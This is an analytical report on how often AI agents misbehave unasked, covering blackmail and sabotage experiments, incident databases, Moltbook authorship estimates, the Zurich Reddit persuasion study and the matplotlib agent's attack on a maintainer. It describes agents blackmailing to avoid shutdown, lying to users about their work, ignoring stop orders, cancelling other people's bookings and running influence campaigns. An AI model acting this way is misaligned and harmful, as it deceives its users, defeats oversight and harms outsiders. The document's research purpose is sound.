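Suppose one agent reaches a decision in 10% of runs and chooses harm in 80% of those, while another always reaches a decision and chooses harm 8% of the time. Both have a harm rate of 8%. If the first agent improves and reaches a decision in 90% of runs, its harm rate rises to 72%. In the researchers' simulated mailbox, harm rates were low mostly because the model often never reached a decision, and the more it had to find out for itself, the less often it did harm. The passive agents in *Agents of Chaos* may have been harmless partly because they, too, never reached a decision.

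The experiment measures tendency in one fairly small, old model. Its numbers may not apply to current models, but the equation holds for any of them.

### Changing the personality file

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) came closest to running an experiment on personality files in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default set-up, four had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules.

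The agent most like MJ Rathbun was Contrarian, whose file made it argumentative. Wilson and colleagues found 33 phrases such as "I disagree" and "however" per 100 sentences by Contrarian, and 11 per 100 by the default agent. Agents with the default file on other models ranged from 14 to 20. The operating rules, which gave some agents more freedom to act on their own judgement, made little difference to how much they disagreed. All four of those agents scored below the default.

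A few paragraphs in a text file affected argumentativeness more than a change of model did. This gives some support to the idea that the matplotlib operator's file mattered. However, Wilson and colleagues measured style, and an agent can often use words like "however" without attacking anyone. They had only one agent for each condition, so chance differences between agents could account for some of the gaps. The scheduled prompt also told the agents in the personality group to engage "per your SOUL.md personality" in every session, which probably made the file more influential than usual.

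Wilson and colleagues didn't let the agents edit their own personality files, so nobody can use their results to judge how far an agent would change its own character if its operator allowed it. They imposed this limit because they took the matplotlib case as proof that an agent can drift into hostility, but the evidence from that case doesn't establish this.

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a test in which it could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved considerably more when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. They suggest that a different name makes the model less likely to act as the well-behaved character it learned in training. OpenClaw users routinely give their agents names and personas, which could unintentionally weaken safety training, though the finding comes from one model on one test.

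### Agents with a shared aim

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a political influence campaign on a social network with 50 agents. Ten had orders to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. The researchers ran three simulations of 50 rounds each under each of three conditions.

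In the first condition, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In the second, they were also told who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and another agent turned the proposals into a plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
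| Density of links among campaign agents (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing one's teammates worked almost as well as planning together, but this holds only for how tightly the campaign agents linked up. On the other measures, knowing teammates produced only about 40% to 60% of the improvement that planning did. The hashtag figures are also uncertain, since the results in the first condition varied a lot between simulations.

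The agents in the first column didn't know they had teammates, yet they still directed 82% of their re-shares to each other. Their posts were nearly as similar to one another as in the other two conditions, and much more alike than those of ordinary users. Because they had the same instructions, they wrote similar posts and favoured posts like their own. An outsider could easily mistake this for a conspiracy. Likewise, when several agents criticise one person on Moltbook, they may have no contact with each other.

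Researchers directed the manipulation by giving the agents a campaign to run, but the agents coordinated without being told which tactics to use. The study shows that agents can organise and have some tendency to do so once they share an aim. It provides little evidence about the effect on people, because the audience consisted of language models. Other researchers have tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were taking part.

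### Whether the models are acting out a script

A common objection to the blackmail test is that the model is only completing a story. Its training data includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so when it is given a threat of shutdown and a guilty secret, it writes the scene that usually comes next. On this view, the experiment provides very little evidence about agents' goals.

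Some evidence supports the view of Kutasov and colleagues that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The model's earlier training data was therefore probably a large part of the cause.

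Other findings are harder to fit with the idea that models are knowingly playing a part, though a model can still follow a familiar pattern without treating it as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when its output described the scenario as a test, whereas a model that knew it was playing a part would have less reason to hold back. Jaipersaud and Creager found that placing a bare conflict in a fictional situation moved their model towards refusal.

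The usual reply to the objection is that a copied pattern still does harm. A threat sent from a real email account is just as harmful to the recipient if the agent got the idea from a novel. This reply is correct, though limited, and it justifies keeping such agents away from sensitive email. It applies equally to MJ Rathbun, whose post resembled many angry outbursts by humans but had a real target. Imitation can also be skillful. To carry out its sabotage, Gemini had to find a weakness in that particular system and make a replacement file that the software would accept.

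But that reply doesn't make the 96% a good estimate of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. If a model blackmails people because its situation resembles a story, the rate depends on how often ordinary work resembles one. Most email accounts don't present an agent with both a plan to shut it down and the means to prevent it. An agent that schemed on its own initiative wouldn't depend on finding itself in such a situation, because it could look for secrets to use. The experiments so far give more support to the first explanation. No model in Anthropic's study blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly waited for instructions.

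Some real situations do supply the cues, however. The matplotlib agent's situation resembled a familiar plot, in which an outsider with a blog submits good work and a gatekeeper rejects it because of who the outsider is. The agent also had a file with an instruction not to back down. An operator who writes a character like that gives the model a role to act out, whether or not they have a particular victim in mind.

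## Counts of misconduct by agents in ordinary use

Researchers need records of ordinary use to find out how often agents misbehave outside experiments, but private users and companies hold most of them. To get round this, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, collected X posts by people about their AI systems. *Scheming in the wild*, the resulting study, found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

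### How the transcript study worked

The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. They also counted behaviour that met only half of this definition, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

The first step was a keyword search for posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The scheming words included "lie", "delete" and "gaslight", and the expressions of alarm included "yikes" and a skull emoji. The search returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, then reduced these to 183,420.

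Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their images and scored each one from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Its instructions were to pick the lower score when uncertain, treat doubtful cases as ordinary mistakes, and give 0 to any post without a transcript. A score of 5 meant that something like scheming was a more likely explanation than a mundane one, even if the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source not fully credible.

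Many of the posts that scored 5 or more described the same events, so the researchers used software to group them and checked the larger groups by hand. The software at first counted the matplotlib attack twice, because some posts focused on the article about Scott Shambaugh and others on a claim that the bot had resubmitted its code under a different persona.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
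| Posts left after screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |
| Incidents that scored 6 or more | 182 |
| Incidents that scored 7 or more | 30 |

Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on where the researchers drew the line.

They checked the scoring on 52 posts that two human reviewers had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the humans' joint verdict, while the two humans scored 0.70 against each other. That is reassuring about the model's general judgement, but 52 posts are far too few to detect a rare error that could still produce many false alarms in such a large collection. If Opus wrongly passed just 0.2% of the posts it should have rejected, about 365 of the 895 would be mistakes.

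### Why 0.4% is not a rate of misconduct

The study found 698 incidents in 183,420 posts that contained certain words and an image or link, and that a cheap model had flagged as possibly worrying. The resulting 0.4%, or about one in 260, is therefore not the share of conversations in which AI systems misbehaved. It can be misread that way because the study's abstract calls all the posts "transcripts". Stricter screening would have raised the percentage without any change in how agents behave.

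Users also chose what to share. People rarely post about an agent that renamed some files correctly, so collections of posts can make misconduct look more common than it is. But someone whose agent wiped a company database may keep quiet out of embarrassment or because of a confidentiality agreement, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Some of the evidence may be fake. The researchers consider links to shared chats impossible to doctor, but those links come from chatbots. For agents that run on a user's own machine, the evidence is usually a screenshot, which anyone can forge. The main safeguard was to have Opus judge whether each post was plausible, and a competent forgery would pass that check.

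Even a genuine screenshot usually shows only part of a session. If a user told an agent an hour earlier to do whatever it took, an act that looks spontaneous in the screenshot may have been closer to following an order.

### The growth in incidents

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the period and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Meanwhile, posts that passed the screening increased by a factor of only 1.7, and posts reacting negatively to AI by a factor of 1.3, so more discussion of AI misbehavior doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. The researchers estimated that incidents grew about 47% a month. When they controlled for both kinds of post, their estimate works out to about 27% a month.

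This increase doesn't show that agents became more inclined to misbehave. OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months, and if five times as many people were running agents by the end, misconduct would have increased by roughly as much even if agents were no more inclined to it. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

Publicity may have contributed too. In February, an OpenClaw agent ignored repeated orders to stop while it cleared out the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about this event. They count as a single incident, but the attention probably led other users to watch for similar behaviour and report it.

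The Centre's later counts don't continue the trend. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Centre recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. July's figure was nearly double June's, as the headline reports, but slightly below the 319 from the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count fell by half and then recovered, and it seems unlikely that the number of agents also fell by half.

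### Deception of users and attacks on outsiders

The study gives no figure for how many of the 698 incidents involved action against an outsider. Of the about two dozen incidents in its table of examples, only the matplotlib attack was aimed at a named person other than the user. Most of the others involve AI systems that disobeyed or deceived their users. An agent running on the Kimi model, for example, failed to start Claude Opus when its user asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist. A coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed and said it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

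Lying to users to placate them is a form of social manipulation. Human direction is easier to rule out here than in the matplotlib case, because users have little reason to tell their own agents to lie to them. If the screenshots are genuine, these cases are reasonable evidence that agents deceive people unasked in ordinary use. Some may just be errors, since an agent that wrongly claims to have saved a file might believe it did. The remark about anger is harder to explain as an error, but a model's later explanation of its own conduct isn't reliable.

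The study's method is badly suited to finding attacks on outsiders, because the target who has reason to complain doesn't have the transcript, which the operator holds. Shambaugh, for example, couldn't have posted the session that produced the article about him. The search terms weren't designed to find such attacks either. The published list of base terms includes "insult", "threatened" and "manipulate", but not "harass", "defame", "smear" or "blackmail".

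The study still included the posts about matplotlib and gave the case an 8, its highest score. The posts can't have included the agent's session transcript, because the operator never released one. In another incident, an agent published malicious packages to a public code library, and the study notes that the evidence was an email exchange instead of a transcript. It has no such note for matplotlib, so Opus presumably accepted screenshots of the article or the GitHub thread.

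The researchers conclude from a personality file the operator later released that the agent acted outside its operator's intentions, but the operator could have ordered the attack separately. The agent linked to the attack under its own name, so the attack wasn't covert, and the study's highest-scoring incident doesn't meet the study's own definition of scheming. The researchers class it as "strategic misalignment", meaning several steps towards a goal the user didn't intend.

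The researchers focused their own reading on the highest-scoring incidents, so they would probably have mentioned a second attack like this one. Such attacks seem to have been rare among the incidents posted on X with pictures, but they could be more common elsewhere.

### Other collections of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller, with 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 of these from its own tests of models' abilities and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously, so at most 26 came from ordinary use. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. This is poor evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse than others, because a company that discloses more will have more cases on the list.

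METR rated how far each agent went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did some of both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to end up on the list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Neither rating measures harm to outsiders, so the collection provides little evidence about reputation attacks.

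The total was still 44 in August, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR was asking companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

The AI Incident Database draws mostly on news reports, which makes it better at finding harm to outsiders. Its *AI agent systems* page lists open-source maintainers as a harmed party in at least two incidents, the matplotlib attack and the British government test. It lists the person who deployed the matplotlib agent as unknown. But journalists rarely cover a deleted folder or a lie about a bug, and the Centre's researchers found only a small fraction of their incidents in the database.

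The database can also add incidents late, as it did with the February incident involving Summer Yue's emails, which it added between May and July. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database gained 148 entries in those three months, 11 of them about agents and cybersecurity. Atherton warns against treating such groupings as measures of how often harms occur. For instance, the batch has a cluster of entries about Kosovo because Atherton searched back through Kosovo's local news. A similar search of software projects' mailing lists might find a cluster of disputes with agents.

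Other collections add less evidence than they seem to. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to reclassify the same database's entries, so it isn't an independent count. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records whether a real party suffered harm, a detail missing from the Centre's study, but it covers only disclosed incidents.

### Further public cases

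The matplotlib agent's activity at SymPy, an algebra library, is the closest thing to a second case in open-source software. Manita and Amari report that the agent opened a pull request there two days after the one at matplotlib. Contributors recognised the account a day later and raised the matter on the project's mailing list. One of them pointed out that SymPy's policy was based on the assumption that a human was responsible for every contribution.

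The Shamblog records no attack on anyone at SymPy, but the SymPy contributors objected after the agent had already faced an angry public reaction and perhaps a rebuke from its operator. The lack of an attack there therefore doesn't show how the agent usually reacted to opposition from maintainers.

Manita and Amari also describe a flood of poor AI-generated contributions. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports in February because they couldn't keep up with low-quality AI reports. These reports wasted volunteers' time, but they didn't attack anyone's reputation, and people may well have asked AI to write them.

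A newsletter from Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells tools for governing AI, describes a case in which more is known about the operator. An Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other members' reservations. Without being told to remove anyone, it tried this on the person at the top of the list and couldn't undo it.

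The operator set an ordinary task, as Ingrid did when she asked only for help with her bird records. Another person stood in the way, and the agent harmed that person to complete the task. It exploited a software flaw, without lying to anyone or damaging anyone's reputation. The case suggests that an agent can harm an outsider without a combative personality file, although the account doesn't include the contents of the agent's file.

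Reports in the AI Incident Database describe another case, in which an agent submitted a fabricated tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. A false tip is an attempt to manipulate the police, and if it names a suspect, it also attacks that person's reputation. The entry's title refers to an "Anthropic AI Agent", which could mean an agent run by Anthropic or someone else's agent using an Anthropic model. The difference matters for working out who, if anyone, told the agent to submit the tip.

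In November 2026, nine months after the matplotlib attack, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still looking for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's account and predicted that both directed and unintentional harassment would become more common.

### The missing denominator

Calculating how often agents attack people unasked requires a count of undirected attacks and some measure of how much agents are used. No source gives either number. The Centre's researchers say they don't know how many interactions passed without incident.

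The available figures are poor estimates of how many agents are in use. Manita and Amari cite a security company's count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, and Moltbook counts its verified agents. The first count may include idle installations and leaves out well-secured ones, while the second leaves out the many working agents that never join Moltbook.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100,000 agents ran for 100 days, or 10 million agent-days in all, and that the public learned of one undirected attack. If every attack becomes public, the rate is one per 10 million agent-days. If only one attack in a hundred becomes public, the rate is one per 100,000. If there were really a million agents, both rates would be ten times lower. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of 1,000, even without allowing for the chance that the operator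 ordered the one known attack.

Attacks could easily go unnoticed. Shambaugh found out about the article because the agent posted a link where he would see it. If an agent published an article without alerting its target, the target might never find out. Manipulation is even harder to detect, because it works best when the target doesn't realise what is happening. Sinan Can Demir, the student, took the British institute's agent for a human hacker. If an ordinary user had been running that agent, Demir would probably have reported a human, and no list of AI incidents would include the case.

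Companies also know of many incidents that the public doesn't. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Many of these may have happened in training or testing and harmed nobody, but there are far more of them than in any public collection.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts this with aviation, where formal reporting systems gather data on near-misses as well as accidents. Aviation authorities also know roughly how many flights take place, so they can calculate a rate per flight.

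Researchers could do something similar, at least in part, for agents that contribute to open-source software. GitHub's public records show when a maintainer closes a pull request. Researchers could find accounts that identify themselves as agents, count how often maintainers rejected their code, and check what each account posted over the next few days. This would show how often a rejection leads to a public attack, which would be much more useful to know than the 0.4% figure. The count would miss agents that pose as people, and researchers would still need operators' records to find out whether a person had ordered an attack.

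## People behind apparent agents

When Scott Shambaugh considered whether a person had written the attack on him, he cited an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents. He added on The Shamblog that it was unclear whether these people were prompting their agents or doing something more manual. The estimate comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University study that measured something narrower than the share of activity produced by people posing as bots.

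### Telling a prompt from a timer

Since OpenClaw wakes an agent on a timer, Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while prompting from a person would make the intervals irregular. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One whose gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also averages four hours, but it scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

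| Timing of posts | Accounts | Share of classifiable accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (below 0.5) | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| In between | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Uneven (above 1) | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | 46,094 | Not classifiable | 82.4% |

The 54% is the share of accounts with at least five posts that posted unevenly. It isn't a share of activity, and accounts with even timing typically posted about twice as often as uneven ones. The figure also depends on Li's cutoffs. In an earlier count, which the paper still includes, 36.8% of accounts with three or more posts over a shorter period posted unevenly.

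Even if the method worked perfectly, it would detect only whether someone prompted an agent to post, not who wrote the post. Someone who tells an agent to post something affects the timing, but the agent may still choose the subject and write the text. An agent that posts at regular intervals, meanwhile, may be following an order in its checklist.

### Other causes of uneven timing

An outage could have made a perfectly regular agent look human. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach early in its first week. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced under Li's rule. Li describes excluding gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention excluding the outage.

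Technical faults have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks on their OpenClaw agents frequently failed to run. Li's paper describes a four-hour rhythm, but Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found no dominant four-hour cycle across Moltbook in its first week. Individual agents could still have kept their own regular schedules, so this finding weakens Li's assumption without refuting the method.

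*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. The researchers examined the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of a 40-day period and found that 99 had irregular timing, though these were plainly machines. The busiest had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Such accounts work in rapid bursts separated by long silences, which produces a very high irregularity score even when no person is typing. The study counted comments as well as posts and used a lower cut-off than Li, so it wasn't an exact repeat of Li's test, but it showed that uneven timing is poor evidence of a person.

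Li relies mainly on what happened when the site came back after an outage. Every agent needed a new access token, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had uneven timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people who were actively running their agents returned first. But a person had to renew every token, so an early return shows only that the owner was attentive. The owner may then have left the agent to run on its own. The outage also left a long gap in the records of accounts that had posted before it, which could itself have made their timing look uneven.

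The paper then contradicts this explanation. It reports that agents with even timing rose to 47.9% of active accounts in the days after the restart, and that they came back first because they needed no manual reconfiguration. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges having no posts known to be prompted or unprompted with which to check the method.

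Researchers could use OpenClaw logs from a few hundred volunteers to find out how often an uneven record meant that a person had stepped in. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists the files that the software keeps, including each session's full history and a log of every scheduled task it ran.

### Later estimates

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, tried two tests on 10,659 Moltbook agents whose owners they could identify. Li's rule flagged 20.1% of them as human-influenced. The other test flagged the 8.8% that met three of four criteria for a human daily schedule, such as few posts overnight or a silence of more than 12 hours.

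Both figures look far lower than Li's, but much of the difference arises because they are shares of all the agents, and only about 39% of the agents had posted often enough for the interval measure. Among those, Li's rule flagged roughly half, close to Li's own result, while the stricter test flagged under a quarter. A weakness of the stricter test is that it used American Eastern time for everybody, so a person in China who posted every afternoon would have seemed to be posting through the night.

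Other patterns suggest a lot of automation. Luo and colleagues found that posts were spread almost evenly around the clock. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found a modest rise between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC and attributed it to people starting sessions during their day. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that the length of an author's posts varied 36% less on Moltbook than on Reddit, as one would expect from agents with fixed instructions.

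None of this gives a reliable percentage. Timing is safer for identifying software than for identifying people, since extreme speed or regularity is good evidence that software posted something. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, picked three Moltbook agents for close study because their machine signatures ruled out a human puppeteer. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows Li's measure but treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior".

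Software can also carry out one person's plan. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found two spam campaigns on Moltbook, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, often within seconds of each other on the same post, and concluded that one person controlled them. Somebody very probably started these campaigns, although the posts and comments came too fast for a person to have typed them.

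A post that sounds like the agent's owner doesn't prove that the owner directed it, either. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' posts on Twitter and found weak but widespread similarities in subject, mood and style. The similarities remained after they removed the accounts that either test had flagged. They think agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, including some that nobody wrote into a configuration file.

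### The posts that made Moltbook famous

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and declared humanity obsolete. Li concludes that people were behind most of this. For each of six themes, Li searched for the first post with certain keywords and checked how evenly the account that wrote it spaced its posts. Three of the accounts posted at uneven intervals, one was between even and uneven, and Li couldn't classify the other two by timing.

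None of the six themes began with a clearly regular agent, which is about what we would expect if regular agents were as likely as any others to start a theme. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were regular, so if we picked four at random, there would be about a 51% chance of getting none.

These themes also became rarer after the outage, with posts hostile to humans falling from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. Li takes this as a sign that people had been promoting them. However, use of the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that drop to an interruption in the site's own suggested topics. Tens of thousands of new accounts arrived in the same period, which could have changed the mix of subjects even if people interfered as much as before.

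The evidence for doubting particular posts is better. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Journalists also found that Moltbook's exposed database let anyone post as any agent. A startling Moltbook post is therefore weak evidence of what agents do unasked, unless someone has records of how it was produced. But these findings don't show that people wrote most of the startling posts, and they are even less informative about GitHub, where the matplotlib agent worked.

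### Campaigns that people direct through agents

In other cases, investigators have found the people in charge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that sold political influence to clients and used Claude to run over a hundred social media accounts. Claude decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The clients' political narratives resembled those of state campaigns, though Anthropic hadn't confirmed that a state was involved.

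This operation shows that one can infer little about human direction from a model's tactical decisions. Even if no person chose the post, the moment or the account for a particular comment, the comment served an aim that a client had paid for. The operation resembles an order such as "deal with Pavel" in the bird-records example, repeated across a hundred accounts.

By 2026, some operators were delegating much more to AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group automated much of its work, including sending deceptive emails to diplomats and officials and watching for anyone who fell for them. Its human operators intervened mainly to refine the instructions. Anthropic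 says it chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how a typical criminal uses Claude.

People kept the strategic decisions partly because the models were still poor at them. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps of an influence campaign and couldn't manage networks of false personas effectively on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks from the start, so Anthropic's estimate of its ability must have come from a version with less safety training. The UK institute's agent, which ran on Mythos 5, did manage a few false identities in July 2026, but it used them against one software project, a much smaller job than a political campaign.

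| Case | Chose the aim and targets | Wrote or sent the messages | Decided when to act | Checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial influence operation | Clients and the operator set the political aims | Claude, through the accounts | Claude | Unclear |
| Russian espionage group | People | AI workflows | Mostly AI workflows | People reviewed what they had stolen |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | Researchers chose the forum and the aim | Language models | Software, after a random delay | A researcher read every comment |
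| UK institute's test | The institute set the hacking task, and the agent chose the maintainers | The agent | The agent | Nobody beforehand |

The two middle columns are almost the same throughout. The UK test differs because the agent chose its own victims and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. An outsider who saw only the messages could not have known that.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

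The Zurich researchers showed that AI-written arguments can persuade people who don't know an AI wrote them. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. According to their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling anyone.

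The process was mostly automated. Software picked out posts that fell within the models' knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised one, they also received the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the user's posting history. The last condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 replies and an AI judge picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winning reply, and an account posted it after a random delay.

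| Source of comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Ordinary users (baseline) | 2.7% |

The researchers report that users never said they suspected AI had written the comments. The personalised comments did better than 98% of the forum's experienced and successful debaters. But personalising them made almost no difference, since the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is well within the margin of error.

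These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted. If people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had persuaded them, the rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments overall, or about 8%. That count seems to include comments that the main analysis left out, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 8% is still nearly three times the human baseline.

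The accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Readers may be persuaded by someone who claims personal experience of the issue, and the results don't separate that effect from the quality of the reasoning.

The main ethical objection was that the users hadn't consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its ethics committee's approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said it was investigating and that the results would not be published,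 according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called the comments unrequested and undisclosed "slop", but granted that people had reviewed them before they were posted. The review was supposed to keep out anything harmful or unethical, yet it let through the invented abuse survivor. Because people reviewed the comments, every one was also a human-directed act. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models can manipulate people, but no evidence that they tend to do so unasked. The reviewer probably added little to the persuasion, so an agent running the same process without human review might have been just as persuasive.

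### The argument from base rates

Someone who has read the threat reports might reason that, because almost every known campaign of manipulation through AI had a person behind it, a person was probably also behind any unexplained attack by an agent.

This inference is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else about a case. It also fits the incentives, since an operator who ordered an attack has a strong reason to hide the records that would prove it, which leaves the case unexplained. But operators who were merely careless hide too, and the inference weakens when we consider how people learned of the campaigns.

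AI companies' threat teams look for customers who are misusing their models, so the campaigns they find are almost always directed by a person. If an agent smears somebody without being told to, there is no malicious customer to find, and the company might never notice. Collections of transcripts from safety tests have the opposite bias. The testers usually know that they didn't order the misconduct, so nearly all the deception they report is undirected. We would therefore conclude that an unexplained attack was almost certainly directed if we treated the companies' cases as typical, and almost certainly undirected if we treated the test transcripts as typical.

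The details of a case can also outweigh the base rate. Suppose people directed 990 of 1,000 cases of manipulation through agents, so the odds that a person directed any given case are 99 to 1. Suppose also that in one case a single agent, openly identified as an agent, attacked a person who had just obstructed its task. If half of the 10 undirected cases fit this description, there are five of them. If 1% of the directed cases fit it, there are about ten, and the odds that a person directed this one fall to about 2 to 1. If only 0.1% of the directed cases fit it, there is about one, and the odds become about 5 to 1 that nobody directed this one.

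Nobody knows the real percentages, but the known campaigns look very different from the matplotlib attack. They had political or financial aims, and the influence operation spread its work across many accounts. The matplotlib agent used one account, posted a link to its own attack, and had no obvious sponsor. An operator with a grudge could still have been behind it. Such a person would hardly ever appear in threat reports, so the reports are a poor guide to how common these operators are. This is one reason to give only modest odds that the matplotlib attack was undirected.

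Other cases fit neither collection. Lewis describes Tom, an agent that Wikipedia blocked from editing. A March 2026 post on Tom's blog complained that editors had interrogated it about whether a human was behind it. The post defends the agent's work and objects to the site's policy, much as the matplotlib agent did, though the passages Lewis quotes don't attack any editor by name. Researchers would need many disputes like this one, along with the operators' logs, to work out a useful base rate, and campaigns for hire are a different kind of event.

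## Who is responsible when nobody admits giving the order

A court could hold someone liable for an agent's attack without finding that anyone ordered it. Claimants in American civil cases generally have to show that their version is more likely than not, and on the public evidence it is more likely that nobody ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh. A claim that depended on an order would therefore probably fail. A claimant would do better to rely on how the operator set up, supervised and responded to the agent.

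### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation law differs between countries. In the United States, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm.

Whether a statement is false doesn't depend on whether anybody ordered it. The need to prove falsity could still defeat a claim over the matplotlib post, because American law generally protects opinions, and much of the post speculated about Shambaugh's motives. Calling somebody insecure is probably an opinion. The invented inner monologue is closer to a factual claim, though the agent hedged it. James Keene's lawsuit against Google involves much plainer statements of fact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the company's AI search summaries falsely said he was serving a life sentence.

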